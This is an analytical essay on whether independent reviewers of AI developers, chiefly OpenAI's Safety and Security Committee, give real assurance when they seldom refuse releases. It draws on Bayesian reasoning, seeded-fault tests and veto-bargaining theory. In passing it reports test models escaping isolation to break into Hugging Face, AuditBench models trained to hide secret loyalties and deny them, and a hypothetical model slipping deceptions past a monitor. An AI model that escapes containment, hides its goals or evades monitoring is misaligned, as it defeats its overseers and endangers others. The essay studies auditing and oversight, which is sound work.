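# Whether External Audits of AI Developers Give Real Assurance When Their Power to Refuse Is Rarely Used

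## Who reviews AI developers and what powers they hold

An external audit of an AI developer is an independent check of the company's safety claims and practices against a standard, using information the company does not publish. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic largely decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to release, and customers, insurers and ordinary users cannot repeat the tests behind that decision. More openness would help only so far, because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so someone has to examine them on the public's behalf.

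Several kinds of reviewer now examine some of what AI developers do. They differ widely in who chooses them and in what they can do if they object to what they find. A few can stop a release, though they seldom do so publicly. Most can only advise the developer or publish a report.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the clearest example of a reviewer with the power to refuse. Its members are OpenAI directors, so it is not an outside auditor, but few outside auditors have comparable authority.

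The committee did not have that authority when the board set it up in May 2024. Its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the other five members were senior technical staff at the company. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the company whose decisions they were to review.

The company rebuilt the committee that September. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it would now have four members:

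- Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony Corporation

The committee gained the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That wording leaves open whether the committee's four members could do so if the rest of the board disagreed. Company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major model, and the committee would approve the framework of criteria that a model has to meet before launch. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) explains that a staff body below the committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses risks and safeguards and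 makes recommendations to leadership. The committee thus depends heavily on management for its information.

The committee's powers gained legal weight in October 2025. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a public mission in its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and allowed it on conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the new corporation. A contract between the two is to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On these matters, its members must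 consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The chair does not sit on the corporation's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

Delaware obtained similar terms. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists among them a promise that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, would not serve on the corporation's board. By September 2026, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not.

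The term about risk thresholds matters because it lets the committee refuse a model that meets all of the developer's own rules. A reviewer who could check only whether the developer followed those rules could do nothing if they were lax.

An approval right differs from a veto. If no model can be released until the committee approves it, every release reflects a decision to approve, whereas a release under a veto may reflect only that nobody objected. It is hard to tell which power OpenAI's committee has. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), written by lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, asks the company to close this gap.

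### What outsiders have learned about its refusals

Days after the agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press, "We have the ability to do things like request delays of model releases" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

Kolter gave a partial answer in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought over its conversion into a more conventional business. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that many other times the committee had asked for more information or data before its final review, and that these requests had also caused delays. He said that the company had not pushed back.

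So the committee has used its power, and the power seems to work. But the testimony came from litigation, not routine disclosure, and it leaves out most of what an outsider would want to know, including which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what OpenAI changed before releasing them. It is also unclear whether the two requests came before or after the Associated Press interview. Someone counting public refusals in November 2025 would have found none, though the true number by then might have been zero, one or two.

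OpenAI's self-imposed delays are even harder to interpret. In August 2026 it slowed the release of Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company used the time to strengthen and test its protections. In September it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, traces that decision to worries among OpenAI's own researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* explains that it did not stay reliably enough within the scope of what users had authorised.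 Neither report on GPT-6.1 Astra mentions the committee, and the public statements are consistent with the committee having insisted on the delay or with staff having decided without it.

A power over releases also does not prevent harm that happens before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The committee's remit does cover development as well as deployment, and OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. It is unknown whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time directors.

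### What counts as a refusal

A *refusal* is a reviewer's formal decision to block or delay a release. A *condition* is a change that the reviewer requires before it will approve one. Kolter spoke in court of having "requested" delays, which sounds weaker than deciding on them. But the memorandum gives the committee authority to *require* mitigations, and OpenAI apparently complied, so it is fair to count the two requests as refusals. A tally of refusals and conditions would miss the committee's calls for more data, which moved release dates even though, as far as outsiders know, the committee had not asked OpenAI to alter a model.

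An *adverse finding* is a reviewer's conclusion that a safety claim is false or unsupported. A reviewer can reach one without having power over the model's release. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch a model trying to deceive its operators, but a tester gets several deceptions past the monitor. The tester has made an adverse finding even if the developer still releases the model.

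An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It may form part of an audit but cannot replace one. A test might show that a model declines to help with a weapon without showing who inside the company can switch that safeguard off. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that the outside work developers commission is mostly evaluation. Its examples are METR, which tests for dangerous capabilities; Apollo Research, which tests for scheming and deception; and Irregular, which tests for hacking ability. The paper found little evidence that anyone outside checks how a company governs itself or whether it keeps to its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes filling part of that gap by having an independent party examine whether a company keeps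 to its framework.

*Assurance* is justified confidence that a claim about safety is true, given to people who cannot check for themselves. Professional auditors define the word a little differently. Gomez and colleagues use a definition from the Institute of Internal Auditors, in which assurance is the *provision* of evidence-backed statements that an organisation's controls are effective. An auditor can provide a statement that gives its readers no good reason for confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how good the reasons for confidence are. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor still relies a good deal on what the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

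### The reviewers and their powers

The table compares five kinds of reviewer. Its entries describe the usual arrangement, and particular contracts and laws vary.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Can it advise? | Can it publish? | Can it certify? | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board; at OpenAI, the nonprofit's board | Yes | In principle, but OpenAI's committee keeps its proceedings confidential | No; it approves internally | Yes, at OpenAI |
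| Contracted evaluator, such as METR or Irregular | The developer, by private contract | Yes | As far as the contract allows | Not usually; it reports test results | No |
| Embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer's offices and systems for a period | The developer, by agreement | Yes | Yes, within agreed limits on confidential material | Not usually; it reports conclusions on specific claims | No known power |
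| Statutory auditor, who carries out an audit that a law requires | Usually the developer, to meet its legal duty | Yes | Depends on the law | Yes, where the law calls for an opinion on compliance | Not by itself; a regulator may be able to act on its report |
| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | The government | Yes | Yes, subject to its agreement with the developer | No | Not under a voluntary agreement |

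Only the reviewer closest to the company has a clear yes in the last column. Most outside evaluators have no power to refuse a release. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant them access to non-public information through one-off contracts, whose details the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Newer embedded arrangements reduce some of this control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, says that Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI from within and to publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This right to publish could be valuable, but Apollo has not announced any right to stop a launch.

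A reviewer without a veto can still lead developers to fix problems. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Neither body issued a refusal to get these fixes. The UK institute's cooperation with OpenAI rests partly on the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, which is voluntary and not legally binding.

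Governments can also put pressure on developers outside any written agreement. In June 2026 OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public because the Trump administration had asked it to, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). Scholars of organisations would call this a gap between *formal authority*, the recognised right to make a decision, and *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In these terms, OpenAI kept formal authority over the launch, but the administration influenced its decision.

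"Rarely used" therefore means different things for different reviewers. OpenAI's committee could have refused more often, so a short list of refusals is at least evidence about how it behaves. A contracted evaluator has no power to refuse, so its lack of refusals doesn't show whether it was satisfied. A better measure would be its adverse findings, including any that the contract prevented from being published. For a government institute working on voluntary terms, the useful measures would be the fixes it prompted and the requests that a developer turned down.

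Whether any of this review gives outsiders good reason to trust a release depends on whether it changes what the developer releases and whether people outside the company can tell. An evaluator who publishes a damning report after launch informs the public but may not change the release. By Kolter's account, OpenAI's committee changed at least the release dates of some models, but the public had no confirmation of this until May 2026. Even his testimony only partly shows that the review changed what OpenAI released, because a model can come out a few weeks late but otherwise unchanged.

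## What a record of few refusals shows

A reviewer that almost never refuses a release may be doing its job well or hardly doing it at all. Developers may submit only safe models, or they may fix problems before the review because they expect the reviewer to object. The reviewer may also approve whatever it receives. Each of these would produce the same record, so outsiders find it hard to judge reviewers that rarely refuse. One example is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves nearly every application.

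### Three worlds with the same record

Suppose a reviewer has reviewed 20 submissions and refused none. Consider three scenarios that differ in how often developers submit something unsafe and how often the reviewer refuses unsafe submissions. For simplicity, assume that the reviewer never refuses a safe submission and that the reviews are independent.

In World A, 2% of submissions are unsafe and the reviewer refuses 90% of those. It therefore refuses 1.8% of all submissions (0.02 × 0.9) and approves the other 98.2%. The chance that it approves 20 in a row is 0.982²⁰, or about 70%. The table gives the same calculation for the other two worlds.

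| | World A: careful developers, strict reviewer | World B: careless developers, lax reviewer | World C: careless developers, strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions that are unsafe | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of unsafe submissions that the reviewer refuses | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Share of all submissions that the reviewer refuses | 1.8% | 1% | 18% |
| Chance of no refusals in 20 reviews | 70% | 82% | 2% |
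| Probability of this world, given no refusals | 45% | 53% | 1% |
| Unsafe releases per 100 submissions | 0.2 | 19 | 2 |

The probabilities in the second-to-last row are for an outsider who initially thought the three worlds equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of World A is its chance of producing the record divided by the sum of the three worlds' chances, or 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.82 + 0.02).

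The clean record nearly rules out World C but barely helps distinguish A from B, even though developers in World B release 95 times as many unsafe models as those in World A. The record should make this outsider slightly more worried. Before seeing it, they would have expected about 7 unsafe releases per 100 submissions, the average of the three worlds. Afterwards they should expect about 10, because World C, where a strict reviewer stops most of the bad work, is now very unlikely. An outsider who already knew that the reviewer was strict would instead become less worried, because only A and C would be possible and the record would be strong evidence for A.

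A longer record without refusals doesn't solve the problem. The reviewer in World B refuses even less often than the one in World A, so each further review without a refusal makes B slightly more likely. Starting from even odds, it would take nearly 300 such reviews to make B ten times as likely as A.

Some reviewers do build up records that long. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve many medical experiments on people before they start. Some of these boards are businesses, as Coast IRB was. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the transcript of a March 2009 hearing, company documents showed that Coast had approved all 356 proposals it reviewed over five years. Its board members cast 2,492 votes, one of them against. Taken at face value, this record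 favours World B over World A by about 18 to 1. It would also fit a world even safer than A, in which researchers almost never proposed anything dangerous. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the count, saying that the company had approved more studies than that and that its own audits had overturned some approvals.

### What the upper bound covers

Statisticians can put an upper limit on the refusal rate even when they have seen no refusals. They find the rate at which a record with no refusals would have a 5% chance of occurring, which is the conventional cutoff. For 20 reviews, that means solving (1 − r)²⁰ = 0.05, where r is the refusal rate, which gives about 14%. If the reviewer's true rate were higher than that, the chance of 20 reviews without a refusal would be below 5%.

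A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of cases, which gives a limit of 15% here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula that also works for confidence levels other than 95%. For Coast's 356 approvals, the limit is below 1%.

The 14% limit applies only to the refusal rate, not to the share of submissions that are unsafe or the share of unsafe submissions that get through. In World B, the reviewer refuses 1% of submissions, yet 19% become unsafe releases. The limit would also cap unsafe submissions at 14% only if the reviewer caught every one.

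Medical researchers face the same difficulty when nobody in a trial reports a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. Similarly, a reviewer that doesn't test whether models deceive their operators will never refuse one for deception.

The calculation also assumes that future submissions will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when each new AI model can do more than the last. And it assumes that outsiders know about every decision. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries as an example. If 99% of a city's residents report that they have not been burgled, burglary there is probably rare, but the same report from 10% of residents leaves much more room for doubt. The public record of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more like the second case. Outsiders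 can't calculate a refusal rate from the two requests for delay that Kolter disclosed in court, because they don't know how many reviews the committee has completed.

### Planting faults to test the reviewer

To tell World A from World B, an outsider needs to know how well the reviewer catches unsafe work. The most direct way to find out is to use *seeded faults*, known defects that a tester puts into the material under review to see whether the reviewer catches them.

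Suppose a tester plants ten faults for a reviewer to find. A reviewer who catches 90% of such faults has a 93% chance of catching at least eight. A reviewer who catches 5% will most likely catch none, and has only about a 1% chance of catching three or more. Ten planted faults can therefore almost always tell the two reviewers apart, which hundreds of clean reviews could not do.

Ten faults are too few to measure a reviewer's detection rate precisely. A reviewer who catches nine of them might have a true rate as low as 61%, by the same 95% standard.

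The test also makes the clean record more useful. If the reviewer refuses a share d of unsafe submissions, and r is the overall refusal rate, then unsafe releases make up r × (1 − d) / d of all submissions. When r is at most 14% and d is 90%, there can be no more than about 1.5 unsafe releases per 100 submissions. If d is 61%, the limit rises to about 9. If d is 5%, the formula gives a figure above 100, so the clean record sets no limit.

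A test of this kind showed Congress how Coast reviewed studies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, invented a medical device company, a researcher and a gel that surgeons would pour into women's abdomens after operations. It sent the proposed study to three review boards. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) reports that one board, which the hearing identified as Coast, approved the study by seven votes to none, and its minutes called the product "probably very safe". The board accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, which it could have checked in the agency's online database. The other two boards rejected the proposal, and a member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

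Dueber complained that GAO had tested three boards when it could have tested 40 or 50. The test does show little about boards in general, because GAO deliberately picked ones with light paperwork requirements, and even for boards of that sort, one failure in three is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But the small sample doesn't excuse Coast, which approved a dangerous study without checking its central claim.

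How well a reviewer catches one kind of fault is a poor guide to how well it catches another. Two of the three boards spotted the danger to patients, but none questioned the researcher's forged medical licence or invented CV.

Noticing a problem does not always lead to a refusal either. According to the committee's chairman, Bart Stupak, a doctor on Coast's board wondered whether the FDA had really cleared the product. Nobody checked, and the doctor told his colleagues that he would recommend approval either way. A test that counted his question as a success would have overrated the board, so d in the calculation above must count only refusals.

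### Conditions, withdrawals, back-checks and incidents

Where nobody has planted faults to test a reviewer, outsiders can look for other signs that it is catching problems, such as the number of conditions it imposes. A reviewer able to spot a serious danger should also find many smaller problems, so a strict reviewer with no refusals will usually have required many changes.

The content of the conditions matters more than their number. Coast imposed one condition on GAO's fake study, which was that the consent form be readable by someone with a fifth-grade education. This was reasonable but had no bearing on whether the gel was safe. The boards that rejected the study asked for a diagram of the surgical incisions and the results of the animal tests mentioned in the proposal. Readers of a published tally couldn't tell these requests apart unless it also listed the subject of each.

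Withdrawals can hide refusals. After the two stricter boards objected, GAO withdrew its proposal before either reviewed it further. A register of final decisions might have listed both cases as withdrawn, even though the boards had stopped the study. The fictitious company still had Coast's approval. US officials considered making researchers disclose earlier boards' decisions, which would have exposed this kind of shopping around, but dropped the idea in 2006.

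A *back-check* is a second, independent inspection of a sample of cases that an auditor has already judged. Researchers have used back-checks on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Suppose that after 20 approvals, a reliable second inspector re-examines five of the released models, chosen at random. The inspector has about a 66% chance of finding at least one unsafe model in World B, and about a 1% chance in World A. Five inspections would therefore reveal a good deal about which world we are in, although a clean result would still leave some doubt.

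Back-checks of medical review boards are rare. The GAO counts about 2,300 boards in the United States, and one of the agencies overseeing them aims for three or four routine inspections a year. At that pace, it would need more than 500 years to visit each board once. Coast's approvals would have been worth rechecking, because the company had about 300 active trials to transfer when it announced that it was closing, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

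Later incidents are also evidence, and seeing one is stronger evidence than seeing none. Suppose, for illustration, that one in four unsafe releases leads to a harm that the public hears about. The chance of no such incident after 20 releases is then about 99% in World A and 37% in World B, so a record without incidents is only modest evidence for A. The chance of at least one incident is about 1% in A and 63% in B, so a single incident would be strong evidence for B.

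Judging reviewers by later incidents means someone has to be harmed first. Congress took up medical review boards in a drug safety investigation after learning that one board had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud. Ketek went on to cause liver failure and deaths. Incidents can also be hard to attribute. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved models that OpenAI was still testing, so we can learn little from it about how often the company's committee approves unsafe releases.

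### Covert tests of airport screening

Seeded faults are routine in airport security. Undercover testers for the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) try to carry guns and simulated bombs past its screeners. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) draws on 12,000 of these tests from fiscal year 2017 alone. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, runs separate tests. Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, counted eight such audits since 2004.

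The government classifies the detection rates, so the public figures come from leaks. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, according to officials briefed on the results. In one test, an undercover agent set off an alarm, and the screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Three successes in 70 is a detection rate of about 4%, close to that of the reviewer in World B. If the tests were representative, the true rate was probably between 1% and 12%. Two years later, Fortune (2017) reported, citing an ABC News source, that the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%. Screening may have improved, but the tests could also have been easier.

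Without covert tests, these failures would have been very hard to see. On an ordinary day no one brings a bomb, so screeners find none whether they would catch 4% of bombs or 90%.

Test results can be unreliable. GAO compared the results of the same covert tests carried out by TSA staff at airports and at headquarters, and concluded that the TSA office running the tests could not ensure their quality. GAO had more confidence in a second TSA office, whose tests look for weaknesses in the whole screening system. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) describes the inspector general's findings as consistent with the TSA's internal testing, which gives the internal results some independent support.

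Getting anyone to act on the results is also a problem. The TSA set up a process in 2015 to deal with weaknesses across the agency, but by September 2018 it had not formally resolved any of the nine that the agency's testers had submitted. More recently, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* revealed that the department had restricted a key finding from the inspector general's covert tests to 13 people. Passengers can draw no assurance from results they never see. The list also left out the TSA's own leaders, so the people responsible for fixing the problem could not use the finding. In March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting for the agency's formal response.

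### Planted faults in AI models

Researchers have begun to test AI auditing methods in the same way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an openly available language model. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a particular country, and not to disclose it when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

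The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second AI wrote many fragments of text for the model to continue. If a reviewer refused unsafe models at those rates and went 20 reviews without a refusal, the formula above would give an upper limit of about 25 unsafe releases per 100 submissions at the lower rate and about 10 at the higher one, and neither limit would reassure an outsider much.

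Real audits might go better or worse than this. The agent's task was easier because it knew that each model was hiding something and could guess ten times. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might find more.

A larger problem is that success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool raised the success rate to 86.6% on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped little with models that had learned from examples and were then put through the tougher of two kinds of training not to confess. Whoever designs the faults can therefore make the same auditor look excellent or poor, and nobody knows which design best matches the faults that arise by accident in commercial models.

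What auditors find also depends on what they can access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an earlier exercise in which several teams searched for an objective that other researchers had trained into a model. The teams that found it relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed.

Tests are also easier to hide at airports, where thousands of fake bombs can be spread among millions of passengers. Ten doctored AI models would stand out among 20 real ones and take up a great deal of reviewers' time. Testers could instead plant smaller faults, such as an altered test result in a safety file or a record of deceptive behaviour in a monitoring log. This would show whether the reviewer examines the evidence closely, but not whether it would be willing to block a release.

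### Whether reviewers would recognise the plants

Reviewers who suspect a test may take more care than usual, in which case their score will be too high. This is a serious reason not to rely on a good score, but it doesn't excuse a bad one. Coast failed even though the fake was easy to detect. Congress asked for documents five months after the board approved the device, and by Stupak's account Coast's staff then needed only seconds to establish that it was not real. The health department missed more obvious hints when it approved paperwork from GAO's invented companies that included the names "Phake Medical Devices" and "Chetesville, Arizona".

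Testers can make a good score more believable by modelling the planted faults on ones reviewers have met before and by not warning reviewers about the test. Afterwards, they can ask reviewers which cases they thought were planted. If the reviewers' guesses are no better than chance, recognising the planted cases probably didn't inflate their score.

Planted faults can also be unfairly hard to find. John Pistole, then head of the TSA, told Congress in 2013 that the testers were like "super terrorists" because they knew exactly how screeners worked. A low score against them may understate how well screeners would do against ordinary attackers. That defence would be less convincing for an AI reviewer. A developer with a problem to hide would usually know what the reviewer tests and how, so difficult planted faults are more realistic.

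### Why a quota of refusals would not help

Although a clean record proves little, requiring a minimum number of refusals would not help much. Suppose reviewers had to refuse 10 of every 100 submissions. In World A, only 2 of the 100 are unsafe, so reviewers would refuse at least 8 safe models.

In World B, the reviewer spots 1 of the 20 unsafe submissions, so it would have to pick 9 others more or less at random to meet the quota. On average, it would stop between 2 and 3 unsafe models in total and block about 7 safe ones. Roughly 17 unsafe models would still be released, compared with 19 without the quota, because the reviewer would refuse more often without getting any better at telling which models are dangerous.

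Developers would adapt too. A company that expected a refusal could fill the quota by submitting a weak model it never meant to sell. Refusals would then lose most of their value as evidence, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the reviewer had found a fault or needed to meet the quota.

A target for the share of planted faults that a reviewer catches would avoid most of these problems, because it rewards finding faults that exist. The tests would also need to include sound submissions, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

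## How the threat of refusal changes decisions in advance

A reviewer can influence a developer without refusing anything if the developer expects an objection and changes its plans to avoid it. Such a change is called an *anticipated reaction*, and it is the best explanation a reviewer can offer for rarely refusing. Political scientists have studied this kind of influence for almost a century, and their models show how an unused veto can still affect decisions, and how its failure to do so can go unnoticed.

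### Friedrich's rule

Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, illustrated the idea with a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. Asked how much public opinion influenced British foreign policy, Crowe replied that it had forced the Foreign Office to change course only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had missed most of the influence. Officials asked themselves almost every day how Parliament and the public would react to a proposed move, and they avoided moves that would force a reversal.

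From this Friedrich drew his "rule of anticipated reactions". If a person or group has visibly caused at least one decision to be reversed, he argued, they probably influence many other decisions too. The rule therefore gives no reason to think that a reviewer has such influence if it has never visibly changed a decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would qualify because of its two requests for delay. But Friedrich also knew something about how Foreign Office officials deliberated, whereas outsiders know very little about whether OpenAI's staff consider how the committee will react.

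Influence can also do harm. Friedrich's main example was Lord Grey, the British foreign secretary, who feared how Liberal voters would react and so hesitated, on the eve of the First World War, to say whether Britain would fight alongside France and Russia. Friedrich called this influence "of the most fatal sort". An AI developer that anticipates its reviewer's reaction may likewise work on reducing the dangers the reviewer tests for and neglect worse ones.

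### Bargaining under a veto

How much a veto is worth depends on what happens after someone uses it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies officials who want to spend as much as possible and propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If the voters reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law, which for many school districts in Oregon was zero. Where it is zero, voters who want a moderate school budget will accept a large one, because the alternative is none. The worse the fall-back is for the voters, the larger the budget the officials can get.

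The same reasoning applies to a developer that proposes a release and a reviewer that can refuse it. Precaution can be scored from 0, which means releasing a model with no safeguards, to 10, which means not releasing it. Suppose the developer's ideal is 2, the reviewer's is 8, and each prefers outcomes closer to its ideal. Refusal results in 10, which is 2 points from the reviewer's ideal, so the reviewer will accept anything from 6 up. The developer knows this and offers 6, and the reviewer approves.

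Without a reviewer, the developer would have chosen 2. The veto has added four steps of precaution, even though nobody has used it.

Now suppose refusing would bring so much criticism that the reviewer would find it as bad as an outcome of 14, six steps from its ideal. The reviewer will then accept anything from 2 up. The developer offers 2, which it would have chosen with no reviewer, and the reviewer again approves.

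| How bad a refusal feels to the reviewer | Lowest offer it accepts | What the developer offers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like an outcome of 10 | 6 | 6 | None |
| Like an outcome of 12 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Like an outcome of 14 | 2 | 2 | None |

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004), a review of research on US presidents, gives the general solution. Leaving aside congressional overrides, the lowest acceptable offer here is twice the reviewer's ideal minus the fall-back (2 × 8 − 10 = 6). The paper concludes that if both sides know each other's preferences, the veto's power cannot be inferred from the number of vetoes. This is the best reply to the claim that a reviewer is useless because it never refuses, but it also undercuts the claim that the reviewer must be deterring bad releases.

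Even when the veto works, the reviewer doesn't get what it wants. An offer of 6 and a refusal are both two steps from the reviewer's ideal, so the reviewer is no better off than if it had blocked the model. The developer keeps the whole benefit of the agreement. Approval by a strict reviewer therefore means that the reviewer found the release barely acceptable, not that it thought the release was a good idea.

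A reviewer that can limit a model's release may get more precaution than one that can only block it completely. Suppose that when the reviewer refuses a full release, the developer may still give the model to a small group of trusted users, an outcome of 9. A refusal now leaves the reviewer only one step from its ideal, so it rejects anything below 7 and the developer has to offer 7. Romer and Rosenthal found a similar paradox in public spending. Most voters can be better off if officials may levy some tax without asking them, because the officials can then no longer threaten them with having no services.

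If the developer and the reviewer already knew each other's preferences, sending a refused model back for another review would not change the result. Cameron and McCarty report a proof, by the political scientist David Primo, that the proposer, here the developer, makes the same offer however many chances it gets. The reviewer can't gain by holding out, because the developer knows the reviewer will accept 6 in the end.

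The model can also produce a record with no refusals when no bargaining takes place. If the reviewer's ideal were 5, it would accept anything from 0 up, so the developer could have its preferred 2. If the reviewer's ideal were 10, it would accept only cancelling the release, so the developer would have no reason to submit its AI model. Outsiders would see no refusal in either case, even though the reviewer would have stopped a release completely in the second.

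All this depends on strong assumptions. Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (Cambridge University Press, online 2012) that the approach places "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". For example, it places all precautions on one line, but a real developer can offer more monitoring in exchange for less testing. People also depart from the theory in laboratory games where one player proposes how to split a sum of money. Cameron and McCarty note that proposers typically offer more than they need to and that the other player sometimes rejects a stingy offer even though it means getting nothing. A reviewer with a sense of fairness might therefore do better than 6, and might occasionally refuse even when accepting would give a better result.

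### Why some refusals still happen

If developers could always predict what a reviewer would accept, the reviewer would never refuse anything. Cameron and McCarty explain presidents' vetoes mainly by uncertainty, because Congress sometimes misjudges how far it can go before the president vetoes a bill.

Suppose the developer doesn't know whether the reviewer's ideal is 8 or 7. A strict reviewer, with an ideal of 8, accepts offers of 6 or higher, while a lenient one, with an ideal of 7, accepts offers of 4 or higher. Either would accept an offer of 6, but that leaves the developer four steps from its own ideal of 2. An offer of 4 leaves it two steps away if the reviewer is lenient, but a strict reviewer would block the release, leaving the developer eight steps away.

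The developer does better on average by gambling on an offer of 4 if it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that the reviewer is strict. At a chance of one in four, for instance, the gamble leaves it an average of 3.5 steps from its ideal (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8), compared with 4 steps if it plays safe and offers 6. It therefore offers 4, and the reviewer refuses one time in four. At a chance of one in two, the gamble would leave it an average of 5 steps away, so it offers 6.

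So refusals happen when a developer mistakes a strict reviewer for a lenient one, and a reviewer firmly known to be strict never has to refuse. This suggests that a new reviewer with real power will refuse a few releases early on and fewer later, as developers learn what it will accept. A new reviewer that has never refused, and whose standards nobody outside knows, has a weaker claim to be deterring anyone. It would have to explain how developers learned its limits.

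A reviewer could use warnings to teach developers what it would reject. Presidents often threaten a veto before Congress has settled on a bill, and in a model that Cameron and McCarty describe, Congress then makes larger concessions. Some threats are bluffs by presidents who would have signed the original bill. An AI reviewer that privately told a developer what it would reject could get a safer release in the same way, and the public would see only an approval.

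A lenient reviewer also has a reason to refuse, because refusing makes it look strict. Cameron and McCarty show that a president may veto a bill he prefers to existing law in order to win a better one later. This incentive weakens as the president's time runs out, because fewer bills remain to influence. By the same logic, a reviewer near the end of its contract has less reason to refuse for the sake of its reputation, even if its standards haven't changed.

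A refusal can also be provoked deliberately. In another model, Congress tries to make the president look extreme to voters by passing a bill that it knows he will veto. A study by John Gilmour, which Cameron and McCarty summarise, found that newspapers had predicted most vetoes, and he took this as evidence that Congress often knew a veto was coming. A developer that wanted to portray its reviewer as an obstacle to progress could likewise submit an AI model that it expected the reviewer to reject. This would make sense only if the refusal became public, which is one reason to doubt that OpenAI's confidential delays were provoked in this way.

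### When the reviewer has to check

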